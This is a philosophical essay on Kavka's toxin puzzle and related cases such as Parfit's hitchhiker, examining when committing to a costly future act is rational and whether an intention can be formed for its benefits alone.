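# Intending a costly future act and being an agent who would do it: when is it rational to commit oneself?

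## The toxin puzzle, and three things to keep apart: the intention, the disposition and the act

A person can sometimes gain by being committed to an act that she will have good reason not to do when the time comes. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) adapts an example from David Hume. A farmer whose crops ripen next week needs help from a neighbour whose crops ripen a week later. The neighbour will help only if he expects help in return. But the farmer is selling his farm and retiring to Florida after the harvest, so when his turn comes to help, he will have nothing to gain by keeping his word. If both men see this, each harvests alone, and both do worse than if they had helped each other.

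Cases like this raise two questions for decision theory and the philosophy of action: is it rational to take on such a commitment, and if so, does it follow that one should carry it out? Gauthier, quoted by Mintoff (2022) in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, describes the general problem: his life will sometimes go better if he can commit himself to an action, even though he expects that, once he performs it, his life will go less well from then on than it would have under some alternative. Such an act is costly, meaning that its consequences from the time of acting on are worse for the agent than those of something else she could do.

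### Kavka's case

The farmer's story involves a neighbour, which raises questions of fairness and trust. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case that avoids those questions. An eccentric billionaire sets a vial of toxin in front of someone. Drinking it would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay her one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. She need not drink it to get the money, which will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, hours before the time for drinking, and she is then free to change her mind. A brain scanner will determine at midnight whether she has the intention, and she has no doubt that it will be correct.

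Her first plan, to take the million without drinking the toxin, fails because if she still has that plan at midnight, she does not intend to drink and the scanner will detect no intention. She also cannot succeed by planning to form the intention tonight and change her mind after midnight. Someone who plans to change her mind does not now intend to drink, and Kavka remarks that at most she intends to intend it.

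In Kavka's story, her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she create a separate reason to drink. She could promise to drink to someone who would never release her from the promise, sign an agreement that gives everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids outside incentives of this kind, along with hypnosis and any arrangement for forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never letting herself off, and she doesn't. Finally, she hopes for evidence that the money goes only to people who later drink. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that nobody has received the offer before (or, in Kavka's alternative version, that past winners drank less often than past losers).

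Fear of the illness is not what stops her. She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. If M is the value of the money to her and s the cost of the sickness, with M larger than s, her four possible results are these:

| | She drinks | She does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intends at midnight | M − s | M |
| She does not intend at midnight | −s | 0 |

She does better by s in either row if she doesn't drink the toxin, and better by M in either column if she had the intention. Her best result is to intend to drink and then not drink. Nothing in the contract prevents this, but she cannot plan to do it. Gauthier says the same of his farmer, who can sincerely assure his neighbour that he will help and later fail to do so, but cannot choose at the outset to do both.

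### What the scanner looks for

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something later, and it normally leads one to do it unless one reconsiders. One can have an intention before taking any step towards carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Wanting to do something, even more than anything else, is not enough for intending to do it. On Michael Bratman's influential account, an intention controls conduct and tends to stay in place without fresh deliberation, and one reasons from it to the means of carrying it out. Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999) argues that people need such states because they have limited time and attention for reasoning, so they cannot keep starting from scratch, and because they can coordinate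 their activities only if they can predict what they themselves will do.

Some philosophers deny that an intention is a state of mind. Elizabeth Anscombe and her followers treat intending as being already on the way to acting, so a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday has in a sense begun to do so. The billionaire's scanner is based on the more common view that an intention is a state of mind, since it is meant to detect an intention that can be fully present at midnight, before the person has touched the vial.

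A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not one has decided to. Kavka uses the word more broadly, counting an intention as a kind of disposition to act, one that rests on reasons for acting. But his earlier article on nuclear deterrence, *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), from which the toxin puzzle grew, gives a good reason to keep the words apart. Kavka allows there that a few exceptional people might give themselves a tendency to act merely by pledging to act. He denies that the result would be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to come from the person's view of the reasons for acting.

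The act is simply the drinking. Laid out in time, the case looks like this:

| When | What happens | The intention | The disposition | The act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This evening | She considers the offer and tries to decide | Forms now, if it forms at all | She may have had it for years, or lack it | Still to come |
| Midnight | The scanner reads her brain | Must be present | Earns nothing by itself | Still to come |
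| By 10 a.m. | The money has arrived or it has not | She can drop it without losing anything | May persist | Still to come |
| Afternoon | She faces the vial | Leads to drinking, unless she has reconsidered | Shows itself, if she has it | She drinks or she does not |

The intention, the disposition and the act can each occur without the other two. Suppose a woman decides in the evening to swim in the lake at dawn, but she always turns back at the first touch of cold water and has never noticed this about herself. She has the intention without the disposition, and in the morning she does not swim. (If she were certain of turning back, it is doubtful that she could intend to swim.) A man who would jump into a canal after a drowning child, but has never thought about it, has the disposition without the intention, and if no child ever falls in, he never acts on it. Someone who mistakes the toxin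 in the billionaire's vial for iced tea and drinks it performs the act without any intention or disposition to drink toxin.

In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele (1992) tests the puzzle with an invented character, Ted, who ends up drinking any liquid toxin that comes near him. At first he mistakes the toxins for water or tea. When he grows more careful, he starts drinking them in his sleep, and he eventually discovers that an evil genius is bent on making him drink them by one means or another. So it is already settled before the billionaire appears that Ted will drink, although Ted has not decided to. Drinking in one's sleep is barely an act, so Ted is an imperfect example of a disposition. But his case does show that we can reliably predict that someone will do something even when he has no intention of doing it.

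### Effects that do not pass through the act

Most intentions matter because they lead to the intended act. Intending to catch the early train, for example, is useful because it helps me catch the train. Kavka noticed that some intentions also have what he called autonomous effects, which do not depend on the intention being carried out. His example was the conditional intention to retaliate if attacked, which may prevent the attack and so remove the occasion for retaliating. In the toxin case, he extended the point to an unconditional intention.

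Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, gives a more everyday example of a person who decides now between two later courses of action so that the question will stop distracting her from an important task. Having decided gives her peace of mind now, whatever she does later. In ordinary life, autonomous effects usually come mixed with effects of the act itself, and this person presumably also has some reason to do whatever she picks. The billionaire's offer is unusual because the entire benefit is autonomous and drinking the toxin only makes you ill.

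### Two verdicts from one theory

On the standard, forward-looking view of rational choice, the rational act is the one with the best expected consequences from the time of acting onward. Gauthier sets out the reasoning behind this view in order to reject it. Suppose I want my life to go as well as possible. I can't change how it has gone already, so I compare my possible actions by how each would affect my life from now on. I have most reason to do the one that comes out best.

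On this theory, having the intention at midnight is better for her than lacking it. Let p be the chance that she will drink if she has the intention. Having it is then worth M − ps to her, while lacking it and not drinking is worth nothing. Since M is larger than s, having the intention is better even if p is 1 and she is certain to be ill for a day. In the afternoon, the theory implies that she should not drink, because drinking would make her worse off by s and could not change whether the money is in her account.

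I see no contradiction between these two verdicts. One concerns her state at midnight and the other an act many hours later, and the two have different consequences. The verdicts conflict if we add a claim most people find natural, that an intention is rational only if the intended act is. Kavka argues that we tend to judge an intention both by its consequences and by the rationality of the intended act, and that this often causes confusion when the reasons for intending differ from the reasons for acting. Here they do differ, and he concludes that she must give up rational action, rational intention, or some other part of her rationality, such as her correct belief that she can be rich without drinking.

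Gauthier instead suspects that a theory has misdescribed someone's reasons if she aims at the best life, acts successfully on the reasons it gives her, and still does worse by that aim than she might have done. His complaint has some force, because a person who would drink the toxin, and so has no difficulty intending to, ends up with M − s, while a forward-looking person who cannot form the intention ends up with nothing. But the intention is worth having on the forward-looking theory too, and showing that drinking is also rational takes a separate argument.

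The toxin case also differs from temptation, where a person's preferences change for a while. Alberts retells an example of Bratman's in *Bratman on Intending*. Before dinner, Ann prefers one beer and a good book. Once she has drunk the first beer, she prefers a second, and when dinner is over she returns to her original preference. The recipient of the billionaire's offer ranks the four results in the same order from start to finish. By the afternoon, the only change is in which of them she can still bring about.

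### Four questions along the timeline

She would have to form the intention this evening. Rudy-Hiller reports wide agreement that an ordinary rational person could not do so just by deciding to, with Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters. Kavka's own explanation is that intentions depend on reasons for acting, and she has no reason to drink.

Whether she should become someone who would drink the toxin is a question about her character or habits, and she could face it long before any billionaire made an offer. It can have a different answer. If the contract permitted a harmless pill that makes people reliably keep their resolutions, someone who was sure she could never talk herself into the intention might still think the pill well worth taking.

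How she can secure her later conduct is a separate question. The son's promise, legal agreement and hitman are ways of doing so. They change what will happen to her if she does not drink, so that drinking really is the better option in the afternoon. The billionaire forbids them because they would remove the puzzle. Outside his contract they are allowed, and the remaining questions are how well they work and what drawbacks they have.

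The last question is whether she should drink the toxin when the time comes. Suppose she somehow had the intention at midnight, the million is in her account, and the vial is in front of her. On the forward-looking theory she should pour it away, since the money is hers either way. In the passage Mintoff quotes, Gauthier holds that it is rational to make a commitment and then consider only actions that fit it, provided one can expect to do better this way than by making no commitment. A million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither, so by that test she should drink.

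## Finding out what the benefit depends on

The billionaire pays for a state of mind at midnight, whether or not anyone later drinks the toxin. The farmer's neighbour wants help with his harvest, and cares about the farmer's state of mind only as a sign of whether that help will come. Anyone who hopes to gain from a commitment should first ask what the other party is responding to, because the answer determines which steps would secure the benefit and whether the costly act affects it.

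### What the other party may respond to

In Kavka's toxin case, the billionaire pays for a present intention to drink the toxin. Someone who sincerely has that intention at midnight keeps the million even if she loses her nerve the next morning. Mele's Ted gets nothing, because although he is certain to drink, he has never decided to.

The other party may instead respond to what they infer about one's disposition. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank 1987) uses the example of blushing. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being a known blusher can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Suppose a shop owner needs a manager for a second shop that she will rarely visit. She wants someone who would not steal even if he could do it safely, so she picks the candidate who blushes at his smallest fib. He gets the job although he has formed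 no intention about whether to steal and may never have a safe chance to do so.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, build a similar idea into game theory. They apply it to four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists usually assume that one player's switch to defecting leaves the other's choice unchanged. Capraro and Halpern assume instead that a player may believe his switch is visible, for example because the other player may sense his guilt. With this assumption, they can account for many regularities in how people play the four games. Their explanation depends on what players believe, so it could be right even if people are worse at sensing guilt than players think.

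A third possibility is that the other party responds to a prediction of the act. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and promises a great reward for a lift home, but he can pay it only once they arrive. Parfit supposes that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert. If he had been trustworthy, the stranger would have driven him home.

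One might object that he could decide to keep his promise, since deciding this would get him home. Parfit replies that he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he can decide to pay, he must believe that he will stop being never self-denying. If that belief is true, his case only confirms that he is better off with another disposition.

Decision theorists usually discuss a later version, known as Parfit's hitchhiker. In Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), the traveller is dying in the desert, and the driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine when they reach the city. She can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, lowers her accuracy to 70%. In Parfit's own story, the traveller loses only a night. The higher stakes in the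 later version make his loss more vivid, but also mean that he owes the driver his life. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that these moral overtones may affect intuitions about whether paying is rational.

In either version, the driver cares about what will happen on arrival, and she can use any evidence about it. The traveller's blush is one piece of evidence, but an enforceable contract would serve her just as well, as would news that the traveller's strict aunt is waiting at the door with the money. The traveller therefore has every reason to look for outside incentives, which the billionaire forbids in the toxin case.

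Sometimes the other party responds only to appearance. Suppose a landlord lets his flats to anyone wearing a good suit. He would accept a well-dressed man who plans to leave without paying the rent and turn away an honest plasterer in overalls. The plasterer could get a flat by borrowing a suit, but not by becoming more honest.

Finally, the other party may respond to the act itself. Suppose Gauthier's farmer is staying put instead of retiring to Florida. If he takes his neighbour's help this year and gives none back, he will harvest alone in future years and the other neighbours will shun him. Say that helping takes him three days and that harvesting alone takes him five extra days every year. When he has to choose, helping is the better option if he has even one more harvest to come, so the forward-looking theory recommends it. He can sincerely promise to help because he expects to have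 good reason to do it. The puzzle disappears because the same reasons support the intention and the act. It returns in the last year before he retires, when helping again brings him nothing.

### How accurate the reading must be

Most people are translucent, Gauthier's word for someone whom others can read better than chance but not perfectly. They fall between Parfit's traveller, who is transparent, and a perfect liar, who would be opaque. For translucent people, the value of being committed depends on how accurately others read them. To illustrate, let B be the prize, c the cost of the act, and a the chance that others read a person correctly, whether or not that person is committed.

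Take a toxin-like case first. A person who would drink gets the prize if the scanner reads her correctly, and she drinks either way, so she expects aB − c. A person who would not drink gets the prize only if the scanner misreads her, and she never bears the cost, so she expects (1 − a)B. Being a drinker pays when

aB − c > (1 − a)B

2aB > B + c

a > 1/2 + c/2B.

If B is $1,000,000 and c is $10,000, the threshold is 0.505, so a scanner slightly better than a coin toss would be enough. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gets a threshold of the same form for Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if he expects the chooser to leave another $1,000 behind. With those amounts, the threshold is 0.5005.

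The stranded traveller's cost works differently. If the driver leaves him in the desert, he never reaches the city and never pays. A traveller who would pay therefore expects a(B − c), while one who would not pay expects (1 − a)B as before. Being a payer pays when

a(B − c) > (1 − a)B

a(2B − c) > B

a > B/(2B − c).

With the same B and c, this is about 0.5025. The threshold is lower because the payer bears the cost only when he has the benefit, while the drinker can end up ill and no richer. When the cost is small, the driver needs only about half as much accuracy above chance as the scanner does. The two thresholds meet at 1 when the cost equals the prize:

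| Cost of the act (prize $1,000,000) | Threshold if the cost always falls | Threshold if only the rescued pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.505 | 0.503 |
| $100,000 | 0.550 | 0.526 |
| $500,000 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| $900,000 | 0.950 | 0.909 |

Topper's driver is right 70% of the time, well above the threshold for a $1,000 fee. If a free rescue counts as zero and death as −$1,000,000, a traveller who would pay expects −$300,700 and one who would refuse expects −$700,000.

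Kavka's case could follow either formula, depending on what the person is disposed to do. She learns by 10 a.m. whether she has the money, so if she would drink only after finding it in her account, she never falls ill without being paid, and the driver's formula applies. But the billionaire asked for an intention to drink, and an intention to drink only if the money arrives might not satisfy him.

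Both formulas assume that the reader is equally accurate about committed and uncommitted people. Neal makes the same assumption for simplicity. To drop it, let h be the chance that the reader takes a committed person to be committed, and f the chance that he takes an uncommitted person to be committed. In the toxin-like case, commitment is worthwhile when h − f is greater than c/B. For the traveller, it is worthwhile when h/f is greater than B/(B − c). If the reader is very suspicious, the second condition can hold when the first fails. Suppose he accepts only 2% of committed people and 1.5% of uncommitted ones, with the same $1,000,000 prize and $10,000 cost. Being a drinker raises one's expected winnings by $5,000 but costs $10,000, so it isn't worthwhile. A traveller who would pay expects $19,800, against $15,000 for one who would not, so commitment is still worthwhile for him.

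The predictor's accuracy rate must also hold for the person relying on it. One of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem is that nothing the chooser knows about herself should change her estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right, whichever option she takes. If the predictor is right about 90% of people, she may suspect that she is in the other 10%. That is harder to believe if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time.

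Neal also discusses predictors who sort people into categories. A person who changes her disposition may not change what such a predictor expects of her. A driver might pick up only schoolteachers, for example. If nearly all schoolteachers pay and nearly everyone else refuses, her predictions will be very accurate. But she will still leave an accountant in the desert even if he makes himself trustworthy, because she responds to his occupation. He can use the formulas to work out what he would gain by changing only if her prediction would change too.

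### Wapner's model

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, does a similar calculation for Kavka's case. In his version, the billionaire makes the offer on Monday, a lie detector tests the person's stated intention on Tuesday, any money arrives on Wednesday, and the time for drinking the toxin is Thursday. He describes the detector by its sensitivity, which is the probability that it classifies a lie as a lie, and its specificity, which is the probability that it classifies a truthful statement as truthful.

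He gives the person four options: she can intend to drink or intend not to, and in either case she can state her intention truthfully or lie about it. He also assumes that intending to drink always costs T, the value of avoiding the illness, even if the detector gets her wrong and she receives nothing. In effect, anyone who intends to drink goes on to do so. For a prize of $1,000,000, a T of $100,000, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, he calculates these expected values:

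| | She states her intention truthfully | She lies about it |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| She intends not to drink | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Her best option is to intend to drink and to say so. With a perfect detector, intending to drink is best whenever T is less than the prize, whether or not she tells the truth. If T is large enough relative to the prize, she should intend not to drink. When sensitivity and specificity are equal, comparing a truthful drinker with a non-drinker who lies gives the same threshold as before, 1/2 + c/2B, with T as the cost c.

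Wapner thinks a rational player cannot use this recommendation. Like Kavka, he argues that she knows on Tuesday that she will have no reason to drink on Thursday, so she cannot honestly intend to. She therefore cannot take either option in the top row, and the best she can do is claim falsely that she intends to drink and hope the detector misses the lie. This is worth $200,000 in the example, but nothing if the detector is perfect. Someone who wrongly believed that Thursday's drinking could affect Wednesday's payment would have a far better chance of getting the money.

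Wapner compares the case to a golf swing. Following through cannot affect a ball that has already left the club, but a golfer who knows an injury will stop her from following through cannot make the proper swing.

He concludes that the model fails, but its top row is a reasonable estimate of how well off she would be if she had the intention. The model goes wrong in listing intending among her options, as though she could choose an intention the way she chooses what to say to the detector. The table estimates how much a state of mind is worth, which is a separate question from whether a person can get into it by choosing to. Wapner suggests using real detectors to test whether people think they must follow through for their stated intention to count, and he knows of no such study.

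### Where the reasoning goes wrong

People often defend costly acts with examples in which the act later benefits the agent. A man who has forgotten his wallet takes his groceries home on credit and returns the next day to pay. Paying benefits him because he will want groceries next week and the shopkeeper knows his name, so his case is no evidence about what Parfit's traveller should do. In a pure case, the act is secret or the parties will never deal with each other again, and nobody else will treat the agent differently because of it. This is why Gauthier has his farmer go to Florida and Neal stipulates that his choosers have no motive to influence any future prediction about them.

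Parfit also sets aside the thief who steals whenever he believes he won't be caught, but who often is. Honesty would be a better policy for this thief, but only because he is bad at judging what will benefit him, and the bad effects come from his acts. The traveller never does anything that is worse for him than an alternative, yet he still loses by being the kind of person he is.

The word "reputation" can obscure this difference. Topper compares reading a person's plans to judging his reputation, and suggests that choosing to defect in a one-off game can instantly damage that reputation. This helps explain why the driver leaves without the traveller. But the farmer's neighbours shun him because he stayed put and broke his word, whereas the traveller's refusal to pay would come after the driver had made up her mind. It can't be what put her off, so she must have responded to something already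 present in the desert.

It is also a mistake to assume that one can fake trustworthiness. Parfit (2001) points out in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that appearing trustworthy while being self-interested would be even better for a person than being trustworthy. She would still be welcome in agreements, and she could break them whenever that benefited her. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this.

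The formulas imply that when the fee is small compared with the value of the rescue, an insincere traveller does better than a sincere one only if he is almost as convincing. Suppose the driver believes 95% of the travellers who would really pay, the rescue is worth $1,000,000 and the fee is $10,000. The insincere traveller then does better only if the driver believes him more than about 94% of the time.

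Some people may be able to fake sincerity convincingly. Gauthier notes that insincere assurances sometimes work, and he limits his argument to situations in which a person can expect to do better by being sincere. According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others and suggested that the benefits of promising sincerely might still outweigh the disadvantages. Parfit asks what those benefits would be for someone who could get away with insincerity. Peace of mind and a good conscience are possible answers, but he doubts that they are enough for Gauthier's purposes. Parfit seems right. Most of the advantage of being trustworthy disappears for a skilled liar, and how many people are skilled liars is an empirical question.

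A gain from having the disposition does not prove that the act is rational. The thresholds compare how two kinds of people fare over the whole course of events, whereas a traveller who has reached the city is choosing only between paying and refusing. He already has the benefit, so he loses c if he pays and nothing if he refuses.

Parfit's example of Kate, a writer, shows the same gap without involving anyone else. Her strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and this makes her work rewarding. It also drives her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. If the desire were too weak to make her overwork, she would find writing boring and be less happy overall. So, if happiness is what makes her life go well, she is better off with the desire, even though the overwork it causes is bad for her. The benefits of having the desire do not make it a good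 idea to work through another night.

Paying the driver might still be rational for some other reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, because if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had bound oneself. That is an additional principle about how to judge acts, and Parfit could reject it while accepting every figure in the calculations above.

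## Whether the intention can be formed just by deciding

By late evening, the recipient of the billionaire's offer knows that intending to drink the toxin is worth a million dollars to her and that the contract forbids every outside incentive she can think of. In a panic, she grits her teeth and mutters over and over that she will drink it. Kavka ends the story there without saying whether she succeeds, but his analysis suggests that muttering won't help. She could easily form the intention at midnight if intentions were inner performances or commands to oneself, or if they were decisions and decisions were fully under her control. Kavka denies that intentions are like this, because they depend on the reasons a person sees for doing the act itself.

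### Kavka's argument

His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. A person can intend an act only on the basis of reasons for the act, meaning features or possible consequences of it that she values. Kavka adds that this holds at least when she has substantial reasons against the act.
2. She knows that tomorrow afternoon she will have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, since it will make her ill.
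3. The million dollars would result from intending to drink, and drinking would do nothing to bring it about. So the money is not a reason to drink.
4. Therefore she cannot intend to drink, however good her reasons for wanting the intention.

Kavka compares forming an intention with forming a belief. Suppose someone offers a man a fortune to believe that it is raining while he looks out at a dry street. He has an excellent reason to want the belief, but the offer is no evidence of rain, so he cannot adopt the belief simply by choosing to. In Kavka's view, reasons for acting limit what we can intend just as evidence limits what we can believe.

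The comparison between intention and belief is inexact, because people have more choice over what they intend than over what they believe. When two films look equally good, a person can pick one and intend to see it, but she cannot simply pick a belief when the evidence is evenly balanced. Several of Kavka's critics rely on this difference.

The second step does not hold for everyone. A person who enjoyed being ill would have a reason to drink. Mele points out that someone with a heroic commitment to honouring her intentions would too, because once she had the intention she would care about carrying it out. He excludes such people by requiring the winner to be convinced at midnight that she will have no reason to drink. Gauthier rejects the step altogether because he thinks drinking can be rational, which makes the intention possible. But someone who judges the afternoon's choice only by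 its consequences from then on will accept the step.

### A reason to intend without a reason to act

Mele thinks a person can have a reason to intend something she has no reason to do. On a familiar view of reasons, she has a reason to do whatever she believes will get her something she wants. She wants the million and believes that intending to drink will get it, so she has a reason to intend to drink. Showing that such a reason can produce the intention is harder, but Mele offers two cases in which it does.

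In the first, Fred slips the toxin into his afternoon tea and arranges to forget about it. Before forgetting, he intends to drink the toxin unintentionally tomorrow. The billionaire would not pay him, because the contract forbids forgetting. Still, Fred intends to do something he knows he will have no reason to do. One could object that Fred intends only tonight's trick and merely expects its result, so the case is not decisive.

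The second case is Ted, whose evil genius will make him drink the toxin but does not care how. Ted can therefore still choose whether to drink it intentionally or unintentionally. He is normally indifferent, but the billionaire's offer gives him a reason to form the intention. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, which he would do only for a reason. He will have no such reason tomorrow, because he is going to swallow the toxin anyway. He therefore decides to drink it in his kitchen at 12:01 p.m., stirred into a milkshake, and goes to bed confident that he will get the money.

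Mele concludes that intentions need not rest on reasons for the intended act. Ordinary people fail to form the intention to drink because they are convinced that they will not even try to. They are convinced of this because they see no reason to drink, so their lack of reasons matters only through its effect on what they expect to do.

Ted is very strange, and Mele admits that he needed such a person to find a winner. He credits Kavka with a less far-fetched example, in which a president believes that if his country suffers a large nuclear attack, his surviving generals will retaliate whatever he orders. The president sees nothing to gain from retaliating, but because he thinks it would happen anyway, he can form the intention to retaliate and announce it to deter an attack.

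Rudy-Hiller gives an everyday example of intending something inevitable. Laura has Tourette syndrome and is stuck in a boring philosophy talk. She can tell that she will start cursing involuntarily within a minute, so she decides to curse now, perhaps to gain a sense of control. The example makes it easier to believe that Ted can intend what is bound to happen. But Laura has a reason for cursing when she does, so the example does not help Mele show that someone can intend an act without any reason for it.

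### Having a motive for the act

Rudy-Hiller agrees that Ted can win the money, but he thinks Mele's explanation needs a further step. He distinguishes normative reasons, which justify an act, from motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain it. For example, a man might have no normative reason to post a cruel letter but be motivated by spite to post it, and he can intend today to post it tomorrow.

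According to Rudy-Hiller, a person cannot intend to do something later if she believes that she will then have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. She does not need to have an explanation ready, as long as she does not believe that there will be none. The ordinary recipient of the offer believes that she will have no such motive for drinking the toxin, so she cannot intend to drink it.

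Rudy-Hiller reads Kavka as requiring a normative reason for the act. Rudy-Hiller's own principle requires only a possible motive, which may be a bad one, so it allows for people who knowingly intend to do something they consider unjustified. This difference may be smaller than it looks, because Kavka speaks of features of the act that the agent values, and a spiteful man does value the hurt that his letter will cause. Rudy-Hiller differs more clearly from Mele, whose explanation ends with the person's conviction that she won't try. Rudy-Hiller explains that conviction by her belief that she will have no motive to try.

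Rudy-Hiller then has to find a motive for Ted, who gains nothing by drinking. He proposes that Ted's motive is his intention to drink, together with the fact that he has no reason to revoke it. He adds that ordinary people sometimes do things out of sheer wilfulness, merely because they have decided to.

This creates a difficulty for his account, because if an intention can provide its own motive, it is unclear why the ordinary person can't expect hers to provide one tomorrow. The natural reply is that, unlike Ted, she will have a good reason to drop the intention before it can move her. But then much of what explains her case is the reason she foresees for dropping the intention, and less of it is her lack of a motive.

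### Whether the million is the right kind of reason

Rudy-Hiller attributes to Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah the view that a reason for intending to do something must be a reason for doing it. On this view, the million is the wrong kind of reason because it is a benefit of having a certain state of mind. Heuer (2018), in *Reasons to Intend*, similarly distinguishes standard reasons for intending to do something, which are reasons to do it, from non-standard reasons, which concern only the value of having the intention. Someone might get a good job offer by believing that a certain politician is a good president, but she cannot form the belief for that reason. Heuer thinks the toxin case works in the same way.

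Some philosophers conclude that the million is no reason to intend, but that would not explain why the intention is so hard to form. Heuer observes that a person who mistakenly thought such a benefit was a reason for the attitude would still be unable to respond to the benefit directly.

Morauta (2010), in *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, examines an argument that the benefits of merely having an intention are never reasons to have it. The first premise is that if something is a reason to intend an act, a person must be able to intend the act for that reason. The second is that nobody can intend an act for a consideration that is not a reason to do it.

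Morauta doubts the first premise, using the example of Will, who loves surprise parties and has one waiting for him next door. The party seems to be a reason for him to go there, but he cannot go for that reason, because if he knew about the party it would not be a surprise.

Morauta is more confident that the second premise is false. He imagines a billionaire who offers him a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, he intends to raise his arm a minute from now. The money will be in his account before he is due to raise his arm. He thinks he could form this intention for the money, perhaps with a little psychological training, and he is sure that someone could. He also describes Claire, who chooses the cinema over an equally appealing dinner with friends partly so that she can stop dithering and get some work done, which is not a reason to see the film.

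A defender of the second premise could say that Claire has ordinary reasons to see the film and that the benefit of deciding only breaks a tie. That reply does not work for the arm-raiser, who has nothing to gain by raising his arm. If Morauta is right about him, the benefits of intending can sometimes be enough to produce an intention.

Reasons against intending raise a further problem for the distinction. Suppose a more reliable weather forecast will come out tonight. That is a good reason not to decide this afternoon to have a picnic tomorrow, but it is not a reason against having the picnic. In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, Mark Schroeder objects along these lines to the view that reasons of the right kind always concern the object of an attitude and never the state of having it. He argues that this view cannot account for reasons of the right kind against intending and believing.

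None of these cases quite refutes Kavka, because his premise applies at least when there are substantial reasons against the act. Claire and the arm-raiser have no such reasons, and Ted may not either. Mele himself argues that, on one reasonable view of reasons, Ted has no reason not to drink, because he believes he can't avoid drinking.

But Kavka's qualification needs explaining. Semerani (2025), in *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle*, notes that we can intend to do things we have reasons against doing, and that we can sometimes form an intention for the sake of having it when nothing in particular favours the act. She thinks the real question the puzzle raises is why we can't form an intention for that reason when there are reasons against the act.

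One possible answer is that people foresee whether they will act on the intention. When the minute is up, the arm-raiser will have no reason to change his mind, so he can expect to act on his. If raising his arm would cause him severe pain, he would foresee keeping it down once the money was in his account, and he would find the intention much harder to form. If it would cause only a slight twinge, he might still form the intention, because people often do not bother to reconsider a decision over something so small. The person offered the toxin faces a whole day of pain and has all morning to reconsider.

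### Whether one must expect to do what one intends

Philosophers disagree about what a person who intends to do something must believe about whether she will do it. Paul Grice, Gilbert Harman and David Velleman hold that she must believe she will. Bratman and Mele require only that she does not believe she won't. Mele's explanation of the toxin case depends on an even weaker condition, that she is not convinced she won't even try. Anscombe suggested that a person can intend to do something while fully believing that she will not do it.

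These views differ about a man who is about to lift a heavy wardrobe and doubts that he can. On the strong view he can intend only to try, while on the weaker views he can intend to lift it as long as he does not think he is bound to fail. The toxin case doesn't involve this doubt, because anyone can drink from a vial. If the recipient believes she won't drink, it is because she believes she won't try, so even the weakest of the three conditions rules out the intention.

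However, a belief condition excludes only people who believe they would not drink. Morauta doubts that everyone who received the offer would believe this. Some people are unreflective, and others think they always do what they intend. The condition therefore does not show that nobody could win. It also does not explain why most people would expect not to drink, and Kavka's answer, that they see no reason to drink, is still the obvious one.

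It would not be enough for her to become convinced that she will drink, as Hieronymi (2026) explains in *Prediction and Decision*. A player may predict that she will lose a match or decide to lose it. Either way she expects to lose, but she has answered a different question. To predict, she asks whether she will lose and considers evidence, such as her opponent's skill. To decide, she asks whether to lose and considers reasons to lose, such as saving her strength.

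Hieronymi also imagines neuroscientists who implant a chip in someone's brain and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them and so predicts that she will go. But for her to walk intentionally, they must still get her to decide to walk, because predicting that she will walk, however confidently, is not deciding to. The same holds for the toxin. Suppose a friend with an excellent record of predicting her behaviour convinced her that she would drink it. This would remove the belief that had prevented her from forming the intention, but the scanner might still detect only a prediction. She would still have to decide whether to drink, and the million is not a reason to drink.

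Hieronymi argues, against some philosophers, that a person can decide about something while she is certain of what she will do. A woman may trust her best friend's prediction that she will adopt a child and still have to work her way slowly to the decision. She can be certain of the outcome because she is certain of how she will decide. Deliberating would be unreasonable only if her decision made no difference. For example, someone with a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness she cannot prevent has nothing to decide about whether she will develop it, even though the outcome is uncertain.

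Ted will swallow the toxin whatever he decides, so it arguably makes little sense for him to deliberate about whether to swallow it. Mele can reply that Ted decides whether to drink it intentionally, which is up to him. Whether Ted succeeds in forming the intention then depends on whether settling that question counts as intending to drink.

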